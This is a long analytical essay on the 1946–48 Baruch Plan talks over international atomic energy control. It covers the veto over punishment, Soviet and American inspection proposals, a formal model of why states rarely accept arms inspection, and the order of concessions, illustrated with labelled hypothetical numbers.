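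With Baruch's clause in place, the resolution passes with the same nine votes. UN members must now join the embargo, and the Council can authorise an attack on the plant. But the Soviet Union still has the plant and its army. The UN has no force to send, and Acheson thought that even the forces envisaged in the Charter would be ineffective against a major power. The Americans and their allies face the same choice as before, between a war with the Soviet Union and a Soviet bomb. If they choose war and it lasts longer than the warning period, each side can make bombs in the plants on its own soil. Barnard did not think any treaty could stop either side from using those bombs once war had begun.

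Acheson was therefore right on the main point. Whether the United States fought would depend on the American public's willingness, which Hancock feared was lacking, and neither a Council resolution nor a Soviet veto would change that.

The clause would have mattered more against a smaller state. Suppose that Poland seized a plant. Under the existing rules, the Soviet Union could protect its ally by vetoing action in the Security Council. Without the veto, the Council could authorise force against Poland, and the Soviet Union would have to allow it or send troops. Wu reports that American officials expected a violation to come from the Soviet Union or one of its allies, so this case was plausible, although Acheson dismissed it by saying that small powers were "not our problem".

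Baruch's delegation had not worked out what the certain punishment would be. At the August meeting Hancock said that control looked easier if no atomic bombs existed anywhere. But this raised the question of how to deal with a violator, and Baruch asked the officers for help. Kenney wanted the United States to hold a stockpile in trust for the Security Council to call on. General Lyman Lemnitzer feared that if no international body had bombs, a nation would gain more by making some and using them. A member of Baruch's staff pointed out that if bombs still existed, the warning period would be very short.

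General Charles Cabell suggested distributing bomb components among several powers so that no single power could use a bomb until the Council called in the parts. Others at the meeting objected that a permanent member could veto the call, and that the delay would defeat the purpose even if the Council could decide by a simple majority. Baruch had told the Commission in June that the bomb "does not wait upon debate", but a Council without a veto would still have to meet, hear the evidence and vote.

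### What an agreed rule could still do

Defenders of the clause can reply that it would mainly serve to deter violations. A government thinking of seizing a plant may take the chance if it expects the other powers to spend months arguing about whether anyone may act. A treaty that lists the offences and rules out a veto gives it less reason to hope for such a delay. There is some support for this in the 1930s, when Germany rearmed while other governments looked for reasons not to respond. But deterrence works only if the violator believes that the others will fight, and Hancock, who had raised the German example, doubted that they would have fought even with official proof.

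The clause would also have made a military response lawful. This was its clearest advantage in the case of the Soviet plant, because an attack on the plant would otherwise have lacked a firm basis in the Charter. The American memorandum suggested that the treaty could also get this benefit by defining "armed attack" broadly enough to include some of the steps that come before one. If the parties agreed in advance that seizing a plant was such a step, the others could use force in self-defence under Article 51 without asking the Council, so the veto would not apply.

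By November some of Baruch's staff hoped to use Article 51 to get out of the quarrel over sanctions and the veto. Acheson told Ross that Herbert Swope, one of Baruch's advisers, was sick of the quarrel, and that the team was trying to read the article as an obligation of self-defence as well as a right. Acheson did not think the idea very important. He may have dismissed it too quickly, since it would have answered the strongest legal argument for Baruch's clause without requiring Gromyko to give up a vote. The Soviet Union might well have refused it too, because signing would have meant agreeing in advance to a lawful attack on its own territory.

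A third reply is that a binding resolution would have obliged undecided governments to join an embargo or openly break their word, and some of the countries that Acheson had assigned to the Soviet bloc might have hesitated. In August, General Leslie Groves made a related point about the negotiations. He said that if the Americans argued for a fair plan patiently and in public, they could be sure of the world's support for whatever they had to do after a Soviet refusal. But if nine members had supported a resolution and the violator alone had defeated it, undecided governments would still have known who was at fault, and only the legal duty to act would have been missing.

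Acheson told Ross that the United States obviously had to set up some enforcement system but should not rely on it too heavily. The system's effectiveness depended mostly on a clear list of violations and a prompt report from the agency, and the Americans could have had both without changing the veto. Baruch's clause added a legal duty for third countries and some protection against the allies of a permanent member. These gains were real but small for a demand that the Soviet Union was certain to resist.

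### Why Baruch could not give it up

Baruch had made it very hard for himself to trade the clause for something more useful, such as wider rights of inspection. He had told the Commission that punishment lay "at the very heart of our present security system" and that it would be a deception not to admit it. Truman had approved the clause, and Baruch had briefed a Senate committee on it two days before he spoke. If he dropped the clause, he would have to explain why a plan without it was now safe enough for the American people.

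His staff also worried about how any retreat would look. At the August meeting Eberstadt argued against even considering an alternative plan, because people would suspect that the Americans had deliberately made an unacceptable offer first and had wanted an atomic alliance against Russia all along. Gromyko had accused the Americans of presenting a take-it-or-leave-it proposition. Hancock explained that he had avoided the word "compromise" in his reply because he wanted neither to confirm the charge nor to suggest that the United States would give way. In private he said categorically that it would not compromise on the plan's basic principles.

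On 2 October Baruch accused Wallace of creating "confusion and division among our people" by leaving errors about the American plan uncorrected, as The Harvard Crimson reported. Baruch wanted the Commission to vote soon, so that the Soviet Union would have to state its position. Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on and had definite information that the British disagreed with him. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Lindsay, 1946), a staff member's note of a talk on 8 November, records that Acheson asked for an interim report. Baruch's aides suggested one that set out the American and Soviet positions side by side. With such a report, the Soviet Union would not have to reject the plan in public and could more easily change its mind later.

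Baruch pressed on, and by December his allies were losing patience. TIME reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had expressed displeasure, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported his demand for an immediate decision. He then made what the magazine called his first concession, letting Canada send the draft back to a committee to align its wording with the General Assembly's disarmament resolution, which mentioned neither punishment nor vetoes. But the report the Commission adopted ten days later still contained the ban on a veto for violators.

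The Soviet Union made a small concession in February 1947, when one of its amendments to the report proposed letting the control agency decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Gromyko was accepting that a majority could outvote his government on some of the agency's work, though he was not giving up the veto over punishment. Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have asked which cases Gromyko had in mind, because the agency's powers were a much less sensitive subject than the veto. Baruch had resigned in January, although Wu blames him for the missed chance, saying that he would accept nothing less than his original proposal. Baruch's successors inherited his demand, which ten governments had by then endorsed.

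## The refusal of inspection

The Security Council could punish a violation only after somebody had found it, and the control agency would find little unless governments let its inspectors in. Without casting a vote, a government could therefore defeat the treaty by refusing inspection.

The Commission's majority tried to keep the veto out of inspection. Its First Report of December 1946 dealt with punishment in one clause and the agency's daily work in another, much as Mexico had proposed. The majority wrote that the permanent members' unanimity rule "shall have no relation to the work of the international control agency", and that no government could use a veto, or any other means, "to obstruct the course of control or inspection".

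Suppose the agency decides to survey a district in the Urals. Under the clause on daily work, the Soviet delegate cannot veto the survey. If the geologists then find a secret plant, the clause on punishment stops him from vetoing sanctions. A government could accept majority votes on surveys and still insist on its veto over sanctions, and by February 1947 the Soviet Union was moving towards that position. The ban on obstruction by other means also covered actions outside the voting, such as locking inspectors out of a site. It could not force a government to let them in, but it made the refusal itself a breach of the treaty, which the agency could report without first proving what the site contained.

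### From national laws to periodic visits

Gromyko's draft of June 1946 provided for no inspectors, because each government would police itself under its own laws. In his 1986 memoir *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Goldschmidt, a former scientific adviser to the French delegation, called this "the very opposite of international inspection". Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled on 26 June that the draft was disingenuous and obscured "the basic issue, which is inspection".

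At a private committee meeting at the end of July, Gromyko complained that critics had misread him. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), he said that his plan did not leave violators to national courts alone, since the Security Council would take international action and impose sanctions if necessary. He did not explain who would discover violations, and he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He said that no inspection could guarantee peace and that only co-operation among nations could make control work.

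The Soviet position changed that autumn, when Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, came to New York for the General Assembly. The University of Maryland's online collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* includes summaries of his cables to Stalin. On 27 October Molotov described a speech he meant to give on the veto, the bomb and a general reduction of armaments. On 7 November, after reporting the American reaction, he suggested adding to the Soviet proposal an international control body that the Security Council would create. In early December he told delegates that the veto would not apply to the daily work of such control commissions.

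Moscow had now accepted international control in principle, and its position on the agency's daily work was close to the rule that the majority adopted at the end of the month. But a permanent member could still veto the Council's decision to set up a control body, and the two sides had not agreed on what that body would do. The University of Maryland collection adds that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement possible, or even desirable.

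Gromyko knew how much more the majority wanted. His 19 December telegram to Moscow, translated by the Wilson Center (1946), relays the draft finding that control would need inspection, accounting, observation, licensing and management at various stages of production. Management was the hardest for his government to accept, since it could imagine foreigners visiting a Soviet reactor but not running one. In early June 1947, as Goldschmidt recalls, Gromyko told the Security Council that the whole idea of international ownership and management was "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

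A week later, on 11 June, Gromyko presented an inspection scheme in the United Nations' *Proposals on atomic energy control* (1947). He proposed an International Control Commission within the framework of the Security Council, with the same member states as the existing Commission and an internationally recruited staff. Mines and plants would stay in national hands. Inspectors would visit them periodically and have access to any facility that mined, produced or stored atomic materials. They could check the accounts against the stocks, weigh and analyse samples, study production as far as control required, and ask governments for explanations. If they suspected a breach of the ban on atomic weapons, they could carry out a special investigation. They could then recommend measures to governments and, where a state had broken the treaty, to the Security Council.

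Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris the next day that the offer deserved serious study. He said the Russians were asking the Americans to raise their curtain of nuclear secrecy, and would raise the Iron Curtain far enough to let visitors into their mines and plants. He thought the chances of agreement had risen "from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty", and that the same plan would have had great influence a year earlier.

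### The dispute over the 1947 offer

The American delegation did not want to bargain over the Soviet proposals. Frederick Osborn, who had taken over Baruch's work at the Commission, telephoned Washington on 13 June. Johnson (1947) recorded the call in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*. The Soviet Union wanted to send its proposals to the committee that was working out the agency's powers. The Americans, with French and Canadian support, wanted to keep them out because they feared confusion and "possible compromising attitudes" among some of the delegations. Osborn (1947) told the Secretary of State the same day that the choice was between "a loose plan encouraging national rivalries" and a strong plan aimed at real control. He was willing to publish the two plans side by side and hoped the comparison would eventually change the Soviet view.

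The majority was less united on ownership than its votes suggested. Osborn told Johnson that Brazil would maintain its reservation about international control of its monazite sands, an ore of thorium. Australia wanted the agency to be allowed, but not required, to own refineries, and Osborn found it difficult to oppose this too strongly. According to Goldschmidt, the delegates spent many sessions on whether the agency should own uranium still in the ground, and finally agreed that the state concerned would own it until it was mined. The British worried Washington as well. A letter from Osborn, printed with another memorandum by Johnson (1947), records Acheson's view on 10 June that a British move to disturb the Commission's work would gravely damage relations between the two countries.

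In August Britain sent Moscow a list of questions about the Soviet plan. According to the Gisborne Herald's *Atomic Control* (1947), the main ones were whether inspectors could visit a plant that its government had not reported, whether a majority could impose minor sanctions or every sanction would be subject to the veto, and whether Moscow would accept any form of control besides inspection.

Soviet representatives answered some of the criticism in the few meetings the Commission spent on the plan. Goldschmidt reports that they said inspectors would make their periodic visits at varying intervals and carry out special investigations only when they suspected a violation. They refused continuous inspection because "it would cease to be inspection and become supervision and management".

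This left a gap where the majority was most worried. An inspector who visits declared mines and plants may notice that some ore is missing and can then ask for a special investigation. But ore from an undeclared mine appears in no accounts, so nothing will seem to be missing. Inspectors could search only if they had grounds for suspicion, which they might not be able to find without searching. The majority's agency, by contrast, could look for undeclared activity anywhere in the world.

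The Soviet text also did not specify who could order a special investigation, how strong the suspicion had to be, or how many member states had to share it. It left the new body to write its own rules of procedure. Even if a simple majority could send inspectors, the host government might turn them away. The control body could then only make a recommendation to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any action against itself. Molotov's concession on daily work was therefore worth less than it seemed.

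The two sides moved no closer. At the end of August 1947 Gromyko rejected the majority's detailed plans for the agency as a threat to national sovereignty, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Russia Rejects Atomic Energy Control Plan* (1947). On 5 April 1948 the Commission rejected the Soviet proposals by nine votes to two. In a joint statement, experts from Britain, Canada, China and France had objected that the Soviet scheme would not prevent the diversion of material, could not detect secret plants and had no provision for prompt enforcement. They also pointed out that Moscow would not set up even this "feeble scheme" until all atomic weapons had been destroyed.

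The Soviet Union replied in the General Assembly that Washington had stressed the special importance of inspection until Moscow offered some, and had then changed its mind. This was an unfair account of the published American plan. In March 1946 Acheson's committee had already written, in its covering letter to the report by Barnard and colleagues, that an agency limited to policing national programmes "offers little hope" of security. It was a fairer account of how some Americans had argued. Ambassador Smith, for example, had called inspection the basic issue without mentioning ownership in the same sentence.

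Goldschmidt, who represented France in writing the joint statement, later had second thoughts. The Soviet offer was in one respect wider than the inspections that most countries accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because it covered uranium mines. He came to think that he and his colleagues had rejected a good offer by holding out for a better one, and that they could not have guessed that Moscow would never propose a wider opening of Soviet territory. His comparison is limited, as he partly recognised, because the later inspections were mainly for states without the bomb, while the 1947 scheme had to satisfy two rivals about each other. He also thought the Politburo might have made the offer because it was sure the West would refuse.

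### What inspectors would have seen

The Soviet government had a reason to keep inspectors out even if it intended to obey the treaty. To find a hidden bomb plant, inspectors would have to travel widely, study factories and question engineers, and they would learn where the airfields, railways and power stations were. Goldschmidt writes that the Soviet Union relied on the secrecy of its military and industrial sites for protection against an American atomic attack.

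This protection was valuable while bombs were scarce. By his account, the United States had about half a dozen in the middle of 1946 and about two dozen two years later. An air force with so few bombs needs to know which factories matter most and exactly where they are. Under the American plan, the agency's first task was a worldwide survey of uranium, so foreign staff would have been working in the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up its last bomb.

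The Americans had less to lose from the same inspection. In the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949), one speaker observed that American maps, apparently unlike Soviet ones, were accurate, and that the United States had no wish to hide its towns. He was defending American openness, but his example also shows that equal inspection rights would have had unequal effects, because Soviet planners could already learn from maps what American planners would have needed inspectors to discover.

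Inspectors might also have exposed Soviet weakness. The German invasion had wrecked much of the western Soviet Union, and inspectors who visited its factories could have judged how long the country would need to recover and how well it could supply an army in the meantime. Stalin also had a secret bomb programme to protect. The Americans could not tell from a refusal which of these Moscow was hiding, because a government will keep inspectors out of its factories whether it plans to cheat or fears attack.

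### A model of the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model of this problem. An arms race is expensive for both sides, so two rivals should prefer an agreement that gives them the same relative strength at a lower cost. The usual explanation for the lack of such agreements is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can remove this fear by letting its rival inspect it, and they ask why states so rarely do.

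Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, A and B, which bargain over something both want, such as territory, in an endless series of rounds. B could build new weapons, which A wants to prevent. In each round A either makes an offer or ends the game by taking a costly step such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. B can then spend an amount *k* on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. A learns of a success at once. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. Coe and Vaynman also assume that opening up never helps B in a later conflict and may help A.

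In an arms control deal, A rewards B for not arming and withdraws the reward if it finds B cheating. B will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

*S* is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, which is also the largest reward A can offer. *G* is what B would gain by arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished. The discount factor δ is below one because *S* and *G* both come a round later. The term in square brackets is the chance that A finds out, either because the attempt succeeds or because monitoring catches it. The left side is therefore B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

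As an example, ignoring the discount, suppose that an attempt to arm costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten, and that success would be worth 60 to B. The expected gain from cheating is 5. If the deal saves 10, then to make cheating unprofitable, A must find out about at least half of all attempts. One attempt in ten is revealed by its success, so monitoring has to catch about 44 per cent of the others. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

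The security requirement also sets a maximum level of monitoring. As B opens up, A learns more about its bases and defences, until A would do better to attack, or to start an arms build-up with what it has learned, than to keep the deal. B will not open that far. Suppose B reaches this point when monitoring would catch 30 per cent of failed attempts. A needs 44 per cent, so the two states cannot make a deal, although both would gain from one. If B could raise the safe level to 60 per cent by moving its most sensitive equipment away from the sites that A wants to see, any level between 44 and 60 per cent would be acceptable to both.

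A deal with inspectors is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough transparency to deter cheating. If the other state's spies can already detect enough to deter it, the two sides do not need inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring had no effect on security, two states could always make a deal, even if one was strongly tempted to cheat. The tempted state could keep granting more access until its rival was certain to detect any cheating, so mistrust alone could not explain an arms race. This conclusion depends on their assumption that full access makes detection certain, which is more plausible for a shipyard than for a country with thousands of laboratories.

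The minimum inspection needed to detect cheating is higher when the forbidden activity is small or quick, or looks like civilian work. The maximum a state will accept is lower when other secrets lie close by, as they tend to in a closed society where the army owns the factories. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making bomb material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Inspectors can watch a few large reactors and enrichment plants without learning much else, but they would have to enter many military bases to be sure that nobody is assembling a weapon. The same comparison would be useful to anyone planning to inspect data centres.

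### Evidence and limits

The paper's best-documented case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his life and his regime. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA was trying to have him overthrown and had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior Americans, meanwhile, took his obstruction as proof that he had weapons.

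This is strong evidence that a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman also argue that, without the trade-off, the United States could have resolved its doubts about the weapons and the war would not have happened. That claim is harder to establish, because the United States wanted to remove Saddam as well as disarm him.

In their interwar evidence, Britain resisted inspection of its forces in the early 1930s partly because inspectors would expose how dangerously low some of its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France learned of the shortages, it might stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, so each navy could count its rivals' ships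 without inspectors. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies.

Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report on plans for a census of armed forces. The report concluded that the more thorough the inspection, the less room there would be for Soviet concealment, but "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". It recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it held that only inspection could verify Soviet compliance. The trade-off therefore mattered to the more open country too. Coe and Vaynman have much less evidence from the Soviet side. They quote no internal discussion from the 1940s, and their earliest Soviet example is a public proposal from 1959.

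The arms races Coe and Vaynman examine account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The model also relies on simplifying assumptions. In its main version only one state can arm, though they report in an online appendix that the results hold when both can. A never mistakes an honest B for a cheat, and each state acts as a single person, with no parliament or rival ministries. Coe and Vaynman also assume that A will respond once it catches B, which Hancock doubted the American people would do.

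### The trade-off in 1946

Coe and Vaynman do not analyse the Baruch Plan, but their condition fits it well. The American minimum was high because the plan aimed at a world in which no nation had its own bombs, where a few hidden weapons would matter far more than among states that each kept a hundred. Civil and military plants also shared most of their processes, and a secret mine could be anywhere in the Soviet Union, the largest country on earth. American intelligence could not substitute for inspection. Most scientific experts had estimated that the Soviet Union would need three to six years to make its first bomb, but according to Goldschmidt, governments disbelieved or forgot the estimate, and many people still thought a Soviet test was years away when it came in 1949.

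The Soviet government could accept only limited inspection because it relied on secrecy for defence. Gromyko's offer of June 1947 looks like an attempt to stay within that limit. Inspectors would have periodically visited sites that the Soviet government had declared, and would have gone elsewhere only with a stated suspicion. That would have revealed some important targets but would not have sent geologists across the whole country. The majority thought it far too little to catch a hidden programme. There may have been no level of inspection that both sides could accept.

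The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants designed international ownership to reduce the burden on inspectors. It would have made cheating easier to recognise, because an inspector who found a government running a type of plant reserved for the international agency would not have had to decide what the plant was for. But it would also have put foreign managers permanently inside Soviet plants, where they would have learned far more than a visiting inspector.

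Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body can ease the trade-off by inspecting a state and telling its rival only whether the state has complied. The control agency might have been such a body, but the Soviet Union had little reason to trust it. Governments friendly to Washington would have held most of the votes, and the agency's staff might have passed on what they saw. The CIA's later use of UN inspectors in Iraq shows that this fear can be reasonable. Gromyko's demand for an internationally recruited staff did not remove the danger, because a government can plant or recruit agents of any nationality.

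The model explains Stalin's motives less well. Coe and Vaynman assume that both states would be better off with a deal if they could verify it safely. If Stalin had decided to have the bomb whatever the Americans offered, perfect inspection would not have changed his mind, and fear of exposure would have been a pretext. Gromyko's attacks on an "international trust" suggest a further Soviet objection, to foreigners controlling part of the economy, which would have remained even if every inspector had kept what he learned secret.

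Still, the trade-off helps explain why Gromyko insisted in 1947 that the ban on atomic weapons come into force before governments concluded the convention that would create the inspectorate. Revealing a Soviet factory's location was most dangerous while the United States had atomic bombs to drop on it. Once those bombs were gone, Moscow could have shown inspectors more at less risk.

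## The order in which each side gave something up

Each government wanted the other to make the first irreversible concession. The American plan put a survey of the world's uranium near the beginning and the disposal of American bombs at the end. Gromyko's draft treaty required the United States to dispose of its bombs within three months, before any outsider had seen a Soviet mine.

### The American timetable

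Baruch told the Commission that one of the control agency's first aims should be to get complete information on uranium and thorium supplies and bring them under its control. He argued that nobody could plan mining and distribution fairly until everyone knew where the ore was.

The United States would give up some things before the whole system was working. Acheson's committee, in its covering letter to the report by Barnard and colleagues, expected Washington to release its atomic knowledge at four or more successive points. Baruch offered enough information during the talks for other delegations to understand his proposals, and more once governments had ratified the treaty and created the agency. Washington would then transfer control of its plants as each stage required. It would stop making bombs, dispose of the existing ones and hand over all its production knowledge only when the whole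 system was working and the punishments were in place.

Part of the reason, Wu explains, was that American officials wanted to know the control system was reliable before it took charge of dangerous plants and knowledge. They also had fewer troops to fall back on after the rapid demobilisation of 1945, and Wu writes that the United States tried to use the bomb as a substitute for a large army. Officials had to consider the Senate too. Baruch told American officers in August 1946 that Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, the Senate's leading Democrat and Republican on foreign affairs, had been most emphatic about the need for stages.

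The Americans had not worked out what would happen between the survey and the last bomb. According to the State Department notes of that August meeting, Hancock expected to need specific proposals within three or four weeks and asked the officers for ideas. General Groves thought the process would take at least five years, even if the stages overlapped.

Almost two years later, Gromyko complained that the proposals were still missing. According to the UN Security Council record for 16 June 1948, he said that the Baruch Plan had a detailed programme for controlling raw materials but no date for controlling the plants that made nuclear fuel, and that none of the Commission's three reports had supplied one. He said that whenever his delegation raised the matter, the Americans replied that stages were a special question for later. Gromyko opposed the plan, but Wu's study largely supports him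 on this point, calling the Commission's treatment of the transition inconclusive.

### How the United States could have stopped

Baruch's speech gave no government a right to halt the process, but the order of the stages let the United States halt it. Baruch said that the agency's charter should either fix the stages in advance or set out how to move from one to the next.

Suppose the Soviet Union has admitted the geologists, and the agency has mapped its uranium and taken over its mines. The next stage requires the United States to hand over the plutonium works at Hanford. Washington says the controls are not yet adequate and keeps the works. The Soviet government can protest and expel the agency's staff, but it cannot make its uranium deposits secret again. The United States still has its bombs and the means to make more, and it now knows where the Soviet ore is. It kept the works without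 having to cast a vote, so no change to the voting rules could have prevented this outcome.

Baruch's conditions left plenty of room for such a refusal. He made the American contribution subject to "an adequate system of control becoming fully effective" and to the country's constitutional processes. He did not define "adequate". Admiral Turner pointed out at the August meeting that the United States had not definitely committed to destroying its bombs. It had said only that it would dispose of them under the terms of a treaty that did not yet exist. He worried that the public believed otherwise.

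General Matthew Ridgway thought that the United States should dispose of its bombs only after every nation had proved its good faith at every stage. Under that rule, a dispute over a single survey could have let the United States keep its whole stockpile. Hancock told the officers that the decision could not be left to American discretion alone, and that the treaty would have to state very specifically which conditions had to be met and who would judge them.

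General Kenney proposed that the Military Staff Committee judge when the time had come for the United States to give up its bombs. This would have turned the practical power to stop the process into a formal one. Any permanent member could in theory have used that power, but the Soviet Union would have had no reason to block a finding that the time had come.

A Soviet planner also had to ask whether Washington would still want the agreement in five years, after at least one presidential election. American support for the plan was uncertain even during the talks. In 1947 Kenneth Royall, the civilian head of the Army, told Secretary of State George Marshall that he could not accept the Baruch Plan as the basis of American policy, according to a State Department record of their meeting.

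### Wallace's two cards

The best-known American critic of this order was Henry Wallace, who was still Secretary of Commerce when he wrote to Truman on 23 July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of how far its atomic scientists had got and of how much uranium and thorium it had. The American plan, he said, asked Moscow to disclose this information at once, while the United States would keep its much stronger advantages in bombs, factories, bombers and bases, and would decide after the disclosure whether to continue negotiating.

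In his letter to Truman, published as *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) asked the president to consider how Americans would feel if only the Soviet Union had the bomb. He wanted a treaty with "a definite sequence of events", which he called the most important single question in relations with Moscow, but he did not propose that the United States disarm first. A month later, Hancock privately told the officers much the same, that the treaty would have to spell out its conditions. Wallace also accepted that Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up in atomic weapons, according to the summary of his letter in Papers Past, but he thought the attempt worth making.

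The letter became public in September, and Baruch demanded a correction. The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* (1946) reports Baruch's claim that Wallace had admitted his errors when they met, explained that he had not been fully informed, and then refused to sign a statement saying so. According to the editorial notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, however, Wallace did not believe he had misinterpreted any of the facts. Wallace replied publicly that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the deadlock.

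Baruch had a fair point. Under the plan's text, the charter would govern the move from one stage to the next, whereas the image of the card game implied that Washington could decide as it pleased. But no charter existed, and the American delegation had not settled what conditions it would contain. Wallace was right that the Soviet Union would have made its disclosures while the United States could still keep what mattered most.

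### The case against banning the bomb first

The Soviet order had the same fault in reverse, and the United States would have been reckless to disarm on its terms. Under Gromyko's draft, the United States would have destroyed its stockpile with no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building one. Baruch told the Commission that a country would want a guarantee of its safety, not just promises, before it gave up a winning weapon. *Soviet's Proposal* (Otago Daily Times, July 1946) added that inspection or sanctions would follow the ban only if the Security Council approved them, which seemed unlikely.

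Gromyko replied in 1948 that somebody might break any treaty, and that states signed treaties anyway. This was a weak answer, because a state that secretly broke an atomic ban might gain a decisive advantage before the others found out. The American monopoly on the bomb gave him a better argument. According to Atomic Archive, the Soviet delegates maintained that fair negotiation was impossible while the United States could use its bombs to coerce other nations into accepting its plan.

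The Americans also had somewhat less to lose than they implied. Gromyko's draft left each state in charge of its own plants, so the United States would have kept Oak Ridge, Hanford and the people who ran them. If the ban had collapsed, the United States could have resumed making bombs sooner than any other country could have started from nothing. That advantage would have shrunk as Soviet scientists caught up, and it would have been of little use if the Soviet Union had secretly built a stockpile during the ban.

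The Commission's majority accepted the need for a ban. In the Wilson Center translation, the draft findings that Gromyko relayed to Moscow in December 1946 call a ban an essential part of any control system but say that it alone could not protect states that kept their word. The report adopted on 30 December therefore placed the ban inside one comprehensive control treaty, according to a news story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

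### The offer of 1948

The Soviet Union changed its position on timing in steps. In February 1947 Gromyko proposed that inspection of all existing nuclear-fuel plants begin as soon as a control convention came into force. Almost all of these plants were American, so the proposal directly answered Baruch's emphasis on ore. When other delegations asked for mine inspections to begin at the same time, Gromyko agreed, and he also accepted that governments would have to set up the control agency before it could inspect anything. These concessions would have opened Soviet mines and American plants to inspection at the same time, but Moscow still insisted that the United States give up its bombs under an earlier convention.

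In the autumn of 1948, the Soviet Union dropped its demand that a ban on atomic weapons be in place before international control began. Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the General Assembly that his government would let both take effect simultaneously. Gromyko had defended the earlier position for two years. The new offer addressed the American complaint that Moscow wanted disarmament first and inspection later, but the Assembly endorsed the majority's plan instead.

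One reason was that the majority considered the proposed controls weak. Vyshinsky had not accepted international ownership, and his government's inspection scheme was still the one the Commission had rejected in April. Wu records that American officials had described that scheme as "concerned chiefly with bookkeeping and reports". If the ban and this scheme had started on the same day, the United States would have given up its bombs in return for periodic visits to the sites Moscow chose to declare.

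Timing would still have been a problem even if the inspection had been better. The two conventions could have come into force on the same day, but the Soviet draft of 1946 had allowed three months for destroying the bombs, and an international agency would have needed years to recruit its staff, survey the Soviet Union and learn to recognise a hidden plant. For most of that period the United States would have had neither bombs nor reliable inspection. Preventing this would have required a timetable that tied each reduction in the stockpile to some inspection already carried out, and the Soviet offer did not contain one.

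When Moscow repeated its offer in January 1952, it added that the control body must not interfere in the domestic affairs of states. A government could have used that condition to turn away almost any inspector.

### An illustrative example

A simple calculation shows why the order mattered so much. The numbers are invented and are not estimates of what either government stood to gain or lose.

One state has to disclose its secrets first. If the other state then completes the process, the first state gains 12. If the other state abandons it, the first state loses 4, because it has shown its secrets and received nothing. If it never begins, it gains and loses nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the process is completed. The first state's expected gain from starting is

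12*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 16*p* − 4

This is zero when *p* is 25 per cent, so the first state should begin only if it thinks the chance of completion is at least 25 per cent. If disclosure would also show the other side's bombers where to find the first state's factories, the loss from a broken deal might be 12, and the required chance would rise to 50 per cent.

| Illustrative case | Gain if completed | Loss if abandoned | Value of never starting | Lowest acceptable chance of completion |
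|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 4 | 0 | 25% |
| Disclosure also reveals targets | 12 | 12 | 0 | 50% |
| Four steps, each repaid before the next | 12 | 1 | 0 | about 8% |
| Other state forfeits 2 to the first if it stops | 12 | 2 | 0 | about 14% |
| First state is building its own bomb | 12 | 4 | 5 | about 56% |

The same reasoning applies to the United States under Gromyko's order. If it stood to gain 12 from a completed agreement and to lose 36 by destroying its bombs for nothing, it should have agreed only if it thought the chance of Soviet compliance was at least 75 per cent.

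Smaller reciprocal steps reduce the amount at risk. Suppose the first state divides its disclosure into four parts, and after each part the other state hands over something of equal value, which the first state keeps whatever happens next. The first state can then never lose more than 1, and it can begin even if the chance of completing the exchange is only about 8 per cent. But the other state now has four opportunities to stop. If each step is equally likely to succeed, each needs about a 53 per cent chance of success for the whole process to reach 8 per cent. Each time the other state keeps its word, the first state learns something that may make the next step easier to judge.

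Dividing the process into stages does not help if the first state gets something in return only at the end. Suppose that it has disclosed three of its four parts, has lost 3 and has received nothing. Disclosing the last part risks only 1 more, so it should now continue even if the chance of completion is as low as about 6 per cent. The other state can exploit this by delaying or adding conditions. The American plan would have put the Soviet Union in much the same position, because the Soviet Union would have disclosed its ore early and the United States would have given up its stockpile last.

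A penalty for stopping reduces the first state's loss and can also change what the other state wants to do. If the state that stops has to give the other something worth 2, the first state's loss falls from 4 to 2 and the required chance falls to about 14 per cent. Now suppose that completing the process is worth 3 to the other state, while stopping after it has seen the disclosures is worth 5. Without a penalty it will stop, and a first state that foresees this will never begin, although both would have gained from a completed agreement. A penalty of 3 reduces the value of stopping to 2, so the other state prefers to finish.

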